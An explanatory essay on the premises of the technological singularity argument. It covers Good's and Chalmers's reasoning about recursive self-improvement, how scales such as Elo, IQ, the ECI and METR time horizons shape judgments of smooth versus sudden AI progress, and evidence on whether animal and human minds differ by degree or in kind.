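# Does intelligence grow smoothly or in jumps, and does it have an upper limit? Two premises of the technological singularity

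## What does the singularity argument assume about how intelligence grows?

The technological singularity, also called an intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines quickly raise machine intelligence far above the human level. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in a timeline by Muehlhauser, 2012, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" for the idea in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word with a 2005 book. Remarks by AI company leaders drew new attention to the idea in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

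The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes several senses of "singularity". The loose sense is ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence reach infinity at some point in time. The core sense, which is the one used here, lies between them. It is an intelligence explosion driven by machines designing better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

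The argument for an intelligence explosion requires that gains in intelligence keep making further gains possible, and that intelligence can rise well above the human level. It does not require intelligence to grow in jumps or to be unlimited.

### Good's argument

The classic version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century.

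An intelligence explosion requires machines to design better machines repeatedly, but Good's few sentences don't specify how much better each new machine would be or how many times this would work. Good (1962) gave more detail in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, but a "baby Newton" or better would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good was assuming that money and hardware would be enough to get from a lizard's intelligence to Newton's.

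Good also recognized that the growth of machine intelligence might stall, leaving machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating and composing at great speed but without much inspiration. He called this possibility a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that none exists.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one is false. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

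1. There will be AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades (the amplification premise).

Chalmers qualifies each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. So a successful ban on AI research would not show that Chalmers was wrong.

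The equivalence premise has little to do with growth. Chalmers supports it by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to match it.

The extension premise introduces growth into the argument. Chalmers defends it by arguing that people will build AI by an *extendible method*, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, because making the copy more exact does not make it more intelligent than the original. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising,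 because people can nearly always improve a program or run a better learning algorithm for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in a commentary that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the premise needs only a small, finite extension, enough to get from AI to AI+.

The amplification premise is much stronger. The first AI+ is AI₁, its creator, human or machine, is AI₀, and δ is the improvement of AI₁ over AI₀. AI₁ builds AI₂, which builds AI₃, and each machine has to improve on its maker by at least δ. If every machine in the chain produces a successor, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, there will be AI++.

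Why should every machine produce a successor that good? Chalmers's answer is the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In symbols, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis is that for any two systems a and b in the chain, with a the more intelligent,

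G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose humans, with intelligence 1, can build a machine with intelligence 1.1. Because that machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it can build one at least 10% more intelligent than the best they could build, with intelligence of at least 1.21. After n generations, intelligence is at least 1.1 to the power n. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure, the machines reach it within 49 generations. The thesis therefore has to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for a few dozen generations.

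In this example δ is a ratio. If it were a fixed amount on some scale, a critic could say that no number of such amounts adds up to the gap between a human and a superintelligence. McDermott made a related complaint, that a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. This is mathematically correct, but Chalmers's definitions exclude the case because they require every step to be at least δ. The complaint works better against the claim that each machine will have a successor of the required quality, and so against the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agrees that this thesis is the argument's most vulnerable point, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

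Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability explodes, and scientific reasoning rises to the extent that the two are correlated. Chalmers admits that the strength of this correlation is an open question.

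Actual AI research mixes human and machine work, whereas in the idealised chain each machine builds the next one alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists ways AI has already helped to improve AI, such as finding a faster way to multiply matrices, writing code for new systems and running experiments on them. The essay counts all of this as recursive self-improvement, even when people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon taper off. Chalmers similarly notes that the chain could in principle start below the human level, with any system that can improve itself or design a better one.

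### Speed is a separate matter

The 49 generations above have no set length. At two years each, they would take 98 years, which is hard to reconcile with "within decades". To support the shorter timescale, Chalmers adds that an AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

Followed to its end, that addition becomes a different idea, the *speed explosion*, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, by which time infinitely many doublings have taken place. (On paper, that is. Physics would intervene.)

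Nothing in this story has become more intelligent in Chalmers's sense, since he does not count speed alone as intelligence. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. The distinction is less clear in practice, though. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He suggests that such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse.

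### Three ways for the growth to fail

Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles" to an explosion, and they bear on different premises.

| Obstacle | What would have to be true | Premise under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits in intelligence space | Humans are at or near the highest possible intelligence | Extension if the limit is at the human level, amplification if it is somewhat above |
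| Failure of takeoff | More intelligent systems are possible, but humans cannot create them | Extension |
| Diminishing returns | Each generation improves on the last by less and less | Amplification, through the proportionality thesis |

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these. In his example, the first machine is 10% better than its maker, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, forever, but the gains compound to only about 21% in total. The process levels off just as it would under an upper limit, even though no law forbids a higher intelligence and some other route might reach it.

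The table leaves out two other kinds of obstacle. A self-amplifying capacity might have little connection with anything people care about, or people and machines might not use the abilities they have. Chalmers thinks obstacles of the second, motivational kind are the most likely to prevent a singularity, but they concern what people and machines choose to do, not how intelligence grows.

### Smooth or sudden, compared with what?

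None of the premises so far involves a jump. People disagree about whether intelligence grows smoothly, but they often measure it against different things.

One question is whether ability rises by small degrees across kinds of mind, from lizard to mouse to chimpanzee to human, or whether there is a gap somewhere. Good's guess about the baby and Newton is a claim of this kind, and it also concerns cost.

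Ability can also be compared across different amounts of an input, such as computing power or training data. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models disagreements about AI risk, discusses whether a system with slightly less computing power than the first human-level AI would be almost as capable or much less capable. If it would be much less capable, a small increase in computing power produces a jump in ability.

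Growth in intelligence can also be measured against calendar time. This comparison most affects how much warning people get, and it can give a different result from the others. If ability rises smoothly with computing power, and a company multiplies its computing power by a hundred in one month, ability will jump within that month. Similarly, a wide gap between two living species can be the result of slow evolution through intermediate forms that have died out.

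In all of these comparisons, growth can be smooth and still happen in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares self-improvement to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two were thirty metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second each. The steps in AI development may last months or years. A jump is a step much larger than expected from the earlier trend.

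Exponential growth is smooth, with no jumps, but it can also be very fast. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while one that doubles every two years takes 20 years.

Thorstad's definition of the singularity hypothesis includes a "discontinuity" in human history, after which human destiny is firmly in the control of far more intelligent machines. Machine intelligence could have this consequence even if it grew smoothly. The usual comparison is the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that it disappears into a nice smooth exponential on a graph of British GDP, while *Modelling Continuous Progress* observes that it seems to explode out of nowhere on a scale of millennia. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman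 holds a similar view of AI. His June 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity* announced that "the takeoff has started" and, as TechRadar reported, described the singularity as happening "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve".

### What the argument needs

An intelligence explosion does not require a jump. In the chain of 10% improvements, each generation is only slightly better than the one before, yet the end result is a hundredfold gain. *Modelling Continuous Progress* makes the same point with a small simulation that has two main parameters: how abruptly AI becomes able to improve itself, and how powerful the self-improvement is. With time scaled to match the world economy, an abrupt start leads to two doublings of output at the present rate of about 23 years each, then one in roughly a year. With a gradual start, the doublings take nine years, four years and about one year. The post calls the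 scaling irresponsible, and these parameter values were the second set its author tried, so the results are not a forecast. They do show that an explosion can follow either kind of start in the simulation, with more warning when the start is gradual.

A jump is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion either. Brain emulation, for example, would probably arrive suddenly, because, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes, 99% of the work towards an emulated brain presumably yields far less than 99% of the abilities. But emulation is also Chalmers's example of a method that does not extend to greater intelligence. AI could jump to human level and then stay there until somebody found another method. In that post's summary of well-known positions, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both a jump and an explosion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects an explosion without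 a jump, and the economist Robin Hanson expects neither.

If intelligence has a ceiling, the singularity argument depends on how high it is. In the earlier 10% chain, a ceiling at 1.05 times the intelligence of the most intelligent human rules out even the first step. A ceiling at 1.5 times stops the chain after four generations, which produces AI+ but nothing that qualifies as AI++. If the ceiling is a million times the human level, the chain passes a hundred times that level in its 49th generation and is still far below the ceiling. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics impose some limit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an eventual plateau as likely even for the most explosive growth, but neither treats this as a refutation of the argument.

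It also matters what the ceiling applies to. A limit on biological brains would still allow machines to go higher, and a limit on one machine design would not apply to other designs. Good wrote that even a ceiling on machines might last only until artificially bred human geniuses began working on the problem.

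## Can intelligence be measured on a scale that tells a jump from smooth growth?

In Chalmers's chain of machines, each one is 10% more intelligent than its maker. This assumes that percentages make sense for intelligence, as they do for height or weight, but no existing test measures intelligence that way. Existing measures can usually rank systems, and some also show how far apart they are on a narrower quantity, such as the odds of winning at chess. The same progress can look steady, explosive or nearly finished, depending on which quantity is plotted.

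### Three kinds of scale

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because they don't show how far ahead the winner was. On an *interval* scale, equal differences are equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, 10°C is about 283 and 20°C is about 293, so 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter.

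The claims in the singularity argument differ in how much they ask of a scale:

| Claim | Weakest scale on which it has a meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A machine is more intelligent than every human (AI+) | Ordinal |
| There is a level of intelligence that nothing can pass | Ordinal |
| One step was much larger than the steps before it (a jump) | Interval |
| A machine is as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse (AI++) | Interval |
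| Each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker | Ratio |

IQ is a ranking within a human population. Test makers test a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of the population, but that does not mean they are 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 700 and 500, and the gap would be 40%. IQ is even less useful for machines, because the most intelligent of eight billion people has an IQ of about 195 by this definition, and an IQ of 1,000 corresponds to no place in the ranking.

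Many researchers think the ranking reflects something real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor, known as *g* or general intelligence, summarises this pattern. Chalmers notes that *g* is widely accepted, but cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that it is a statistical artefact. The mathematics does not settle the dispute, because any set of tests that all correlate positively will yield a common factor, whether or not the scores have a single cause.

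Even if g is real in humans, it may not exist elsewhere. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics too, but a pocket calculator that can do the same multiplication is not. Chalmers accepts that correlations found among humans may not hold among animals or machines.

### The same progress in chess, three ways

Chess has a better scale than IQ. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning (leaving draws aside), and a lead of D points means odds of 10 to the power D/400. Suppose a chess program starts level with a human opponent whose strength never changes, then gains 400 points every decade.

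| Decade | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress can be correctly described as linear in Elo points, exponential in odds, or, in games won, as one large jump followed by a plateau.

The choice of scale also affects what counts as a jump. An observer at the end of the second decade who plots the odds and extends a straight line through the last two points will predict odds of 190 to 1 for the next decade. The actual odds of 1,000 to 1 are far above that trend and look like a jump, but an observer who plots Elo points sees nothing unusual.

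In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord traces some confusion about AI progress to the choice of measure. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a paper that finds only linear improvement in chess programs could equally well have reported exponential improvement. Ord finds little agreement, or even discussion, about which measure of AI is the natural one, or whether there is any fact of the matter.

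### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers concedes that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

In the chain of 10% improvements, humans have intelligence 1 and each machine multiplies the figure by 1.1. If we instead score every system as 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of its old score, humans still score 1, but the first machine scores 1.041, the second 1.083, and the 49th only 3.03. The gain per generation shrinks from 4.1% to 1.4% by the 49th machine, so the proportionality thesis is false on this scale. Reaching a hundred times the human score now takes 2,392 generations instead of 49, although the machines are the same.

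One of Chalmers's answers is to admit only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. On such a measure, a hundredfold increase has to produce something people would reasonably call superintelligent. This restriction is sensible but vague, and intuitions based on humans and animals may be a poor guide to machines far beyond both.

His other answer is to replace intelligence with the two capacities from his alternative version of the argument. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. G still has to satisfy the ratio condition in the proportionality thesis. H has to satisfy a much weaker condition, which Chalmers calls *loose tracking*. For every level y of H, there must be some level x of G such that any system with G above x has H above y.

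Loose tracking depends only on the order of the levels, so the numbering of H doesn't matter. Suppose the level of interest is a machine that can do a large research team's yearly work in a week. Scoring that level as 10 or as 10,000 doesn't change whether a high enough G guarantees it. The ratio condition on G has to hold on only one measure of G. If it does, and H follows, then H will pass the level of interest, even if some other measure of G gives shrinking percentages.

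With loose tracking, H may lag far behind G. In Chalmers's illustration, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, rather than the 49 needed if H kept pace with G. Loose tracking fails completely if H levels off while G keeps rising. Chalmers reduces this risk in two ways. First, the link between G and H has to hold only within one type of system that people can build. Second, G may track the ability to *create* systems with H, even if it does not track H itself. For example, he doubts that better designers are happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems.

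### What a change of measure leaves alone

Ord's essay calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Any quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense. The shape of the curve still depends on which one is plotted, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows in a straight line. But if the quantity goes to infinity by some finite date, its logarithm does so by the same date. People who plot similar measures can therefore disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential, but not about whether it is singular.

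This result is of limited use for interpreting data. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite in a finite time. Over any finite period, two similar measures can still produce very different curves.

*Effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software, could in principle grow without limit while broad ability levelled off. In Chalmers's terms, this would be an explosion in G without one in H. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such a check, even unlimited computing power might not be enough for similar progress.

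### How the ECI works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, resembles an Elo rating with tests in place of opponents. AI researchers' standard tests, called benchmarks, are usually too easy or too hard to compare models released years apart. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that the formula

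expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

fits the actual scores as well as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On one of them, WeirdML, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On the other, ARC-AGI, it needs only about 13. If AI improved at a perfectly steady pace, the rise on ARC-AGI would look nearly three times as abrupt.

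The ECI removes that distortion, but it is not a ratio scale. Epoch AI sets its units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, about 15% more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses different units, in which GPT-5 scores 35% or 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is compared.

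Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This equality comes largely from the S-shaped curve that the formula uses to relate capability to benchmark scores. Under that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

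The formula also gives each model a single capability, a simplification that Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models. It still works fairly well. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and on benchmarks with more than 25 scores it explained 71% of the variation on average. AI models, like people, apparently have something like a common factor behind their scores on different tests. Several Claude models, however, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

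An average over benchmarks can therefore hide a narrow advance. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. If test makers add many coding benchmarks just when companies are concentrating on coding, the general index may rise faster even though progress in other fields has not sped up. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index for single fields such as mathematics or software engineering.

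### How the time horizon works

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in units of human working time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, or another chosen threshold. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks range from small computer operations to software engineering and machine learning research.

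The time horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, as METR (2026) clarified in January. People often take it to be the length of time that the AI can work on its own, but a model with an eight-hour horizon may need only minutes to do work that takes a person eight hours.

Time horizons have grown exponentially while the ECI has risen in closer to a straight line, but much of this contrast comes from the units. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the *logarithm* of its time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. Equal gains in ECI points therefore multiply the horizon by roughly equal factors, much as equal gains in Elo points multiply the odds of winning.

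Hours are more concrete than ECI points, but they are not necessarily the true unit of intelligence. If intelligence were proportional to the time horizon, going from four hours to eight would add as much intelligence as all previous AI research, because each doubling adds as much as the total before it.

The hours also depend on whose work the researchers timed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen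 if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, for example, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Uncertainty also grows as models master more of the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By November, model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

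A time horizon could even become infinite without general intelligence. If a model has a fixed 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its 50% time horizon is about 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon is 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. Yet the model's hourly reliability has risen only from 99% to 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to a problem in the early mathematics of black holes, where a quantity became infinite at the edge of the hole only because of the coordinates physicists were using. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR sets. It might still be unable to learn continually, to learn from few examples or to be creative, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

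### Many dimensions, or one?

A more radical objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a scale could measure. The writer Kevin Kelly makes this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. Kelly challenges readers to rank animals such as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence, and argues that no scientific evidence supports any such order. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

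That conclusion goes too far. If one system is better at remembering acorns and another at everything else, which is more intelligent depends on how much acorns count. But a machine that was better than every human in every dimension would be more intelligent however the dimensions were weighted. Kelly replies that this will not happen, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. That is a prediction about what people can build, and it does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions. The machine would also need to outperform only humans, not every specialised system.

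Kelly also denies that AI has been improving exponentially. When he asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so exponential progress in computing adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly considers this almost the opposite of an explosion. But nobody has shown that each level adds the same amount of intelligence, just as nobody has shown that every gain of 400 Elo points adds the same amount of chess ability.

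In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from ten million, the first is more intelligent. On this definition, the ECI and the time horizon do not measure intelligence directly. Both could rise for years because companies used more data and computing power, without systems learning any more efficiently.

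In an earlier essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred that every intelligence is specialised, as an octopus's is in being an octopus and a human's is in being human.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, nearly all of which are patternless, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates this with methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. A more general method, Laplace's rule, estimates the bias from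 the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well on the 73% coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But if the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate just settles at a one-in-three chance of heads, while a human will notice the pattern and predict every flip.

This gives an order from less general to more general, and Yudkowsky places humans above octopuses in it, because humans can walk on the Moon. It is a good answer to the claim that all intelligences are equally specialised. But Yudkowsky himself calls the ordering informal and applies it only to large differences, and it does not give the distance between one level and the next. (A formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter does attach numbers to generality.)

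### Comparisons that need no perfect scale

Replacing a measure with its logarithm changes how far apart systems score, but not which one scores higher. Questions about order, such as whether a machine has overtaken the best human at a given activity, therefore have the same answer on both scales.

Dates also stay the same when the scale changes. If one company's best model matches a rival's score six months later, the delay is six months whether the scores are in ECI points, hours or odds. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale, when the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. That is a gap of about four months, which is easier to interpret than 0.2 units.

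Dates can also help show whether an apparent acceleration is real. A suitable scale can turn any one company's uneven progress into a straight line, but it will bend the line of a second company that passed through the same levels earlier at a steady pace. When companies at different levels all speed up at the same time, the scale is an unlikely explanation, unless the tests also changed then. Predicting when AI will reach a level nobody has reached is harder, because the forecast depends on the scale, as it did for the two chess observers.

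Fixed tasks allow the most concrete comparisons. Researchers can give every new model the same programming problems and record how many it solves, how long it takes and what it costs. These quantities have true zeros, so it makes sense to say that one model costs half as much as another, even if nobody can say whether it is twice as intelligent. But all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. This is a central issue in the debate over emergent abilities.

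## Do animal minds differ from human minds by degree or in kind?

Discussions of superintelligence often place a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary human and a genius on a single line, with machines moving along it. Chalmers uses a similar scale when he defines AI++ by the distance between a human and a mouse. Human intelligence is more of what other animals already have if the line is continuous, but if there is a gap between chimpanzees and humans, increasing those same abilities may not be enough to reach human intelligence.

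In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin accepted that humans are mentally far ahead of even the cleverest apes, but called the difference "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He thought the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate species fill the wider gap. When some critics asked at what point animals become capable of abstract thought, Darwin answered in a later edition that nobody can say at what age children do either.

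Comparative psychologists have mostly agreed with Darwin that the difference is one of degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued instead that a "functional discontinuity" separates the human mind from all others, and the journal printed more than twenty replies alongside. Part of the dispute is about the word "kind". Gordon Burghardt, one of the respondents, borrowed distinctions from the philosopher Mortimer Adler. Two species can seem to differ in kind because the species between them have died out. They can also differ because a continuous quantity has crossed a threshold, as when water cools steadily and then turns to ice. A radical difference would require an ingredient, such as a soul, that one species has and the other lacks.

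Penn and colleagues write that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree, and that there would be no significant gap between humans and other animals if every organism that ever lived were still alive. They claim only that no living species except ours has a certain ability. Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the size of the gap depends heavily on which species happen to have survived. It was a lot smaller about 40,000 years ago, when humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, and it will widen again if the great apes die out.

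### Relations between relations

This ability is reasoning about *higher-order relations*, which are relations between relations. "The cup is bigger than the spoon" describes a relation between two things. To see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, a child has to compare two relations, even though neither the animals nor their homes look alike. Preschool children can do this, but Penn and colleagues think no other animal can. They also think that language, explanation by hidden causes and reasoning about other people's beliefs depend partly on this ability.

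Some animals pass a test that seems to require comparing relations between objects. In *relational matching*, the experimenter shows an animal a sample pair of objects, and the animal chooses between two other pairs. The correct choice is the pair of identical objects if the sample objects are identical, even though the objects in the chosen pair are new, and the pair of different objects if the sample objects differ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed with larger sets.

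Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how much variety each display contains, which information theory measures as entropy. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, however many icons there are. A display of two different icons has 1 bit, and one of sixteen different icons has 4. The animal only has to match a varied display with a varied one and a uniform display with a uniform one.

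An experiment on two baboons and two humans supports this explanation. All four learned the task with sets of sixteen icons, and the experimenters then cut the sample to two. This made almost no difference to the humans. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were identical, but fell to chance when they were different. An animal that judges variety would be expected to fail in this way, because the variety of the differing icons had dropped from 4 bits to 1, which is harder to tell from the 0 bits of identical icons.

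Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming objected that this does not explain the difference between monkeys and chimpanzees. Rhesus monkeys can learn to tell an identical pair from a different one, so they can detect a single bit of variety. But they failed relational matching even after thousands of trials, while chimpanzees passed. Penn and colleagues answered that relational matching may take more processing or finer sensitivity. That may be true, but then judging variety is not the whole explanation.

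The evidence that animals understand true analogies is weaker. It comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who in a 1981 experiment seemed to recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has replicated the result. Researchers later tested Sarah on analogies between geometric shapes and found that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

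Even if the gap is real, it may not be innate. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie noted that in one study, five chimpanzees were tested on relational matching, and the four that had learned to use symbols passed while the fifth failed. Three-year-old children choose at random on the same task, but do far better if the experimenter names the relation, for example "double". Symbols cannot be necessary, because the orangutans and the gorilla passed without such training. But if a word can help a child this much, part of the difference between adult humans and apes is probably due to language and teaching.

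A few highly trained animals have also done things that are hard to explain by perception alone. Louis Herman and colleagues taught a dolphin, Akeakamai, to follow three-gesture instructions, and she understood new combinations of four and five gestures on the first trial. Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot, Alex, to use the same spoken words for quantities and for written numerals, without ever pairing the numerals with the quantities. Alex could then say which of two numerals was bigger. These results count against a strict claim that animals never combine abstract rules, but they do not show that the gap between animal and human minds is small, since both animals had years of unusual teaching and neither came close to what a five-year-old can do with language.

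### Apes and two-year-olds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the broadest direct comparison, giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The tests took three to five hours per participant. Physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and choosing the larger of two quantities, and social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a demonstrated solution. The table shows the percentage of correct responses in each of the six task groups.

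| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on physical tasks, but children averaged 74% on social tasks and chimpanzees 36%. If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire nearly everything else. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

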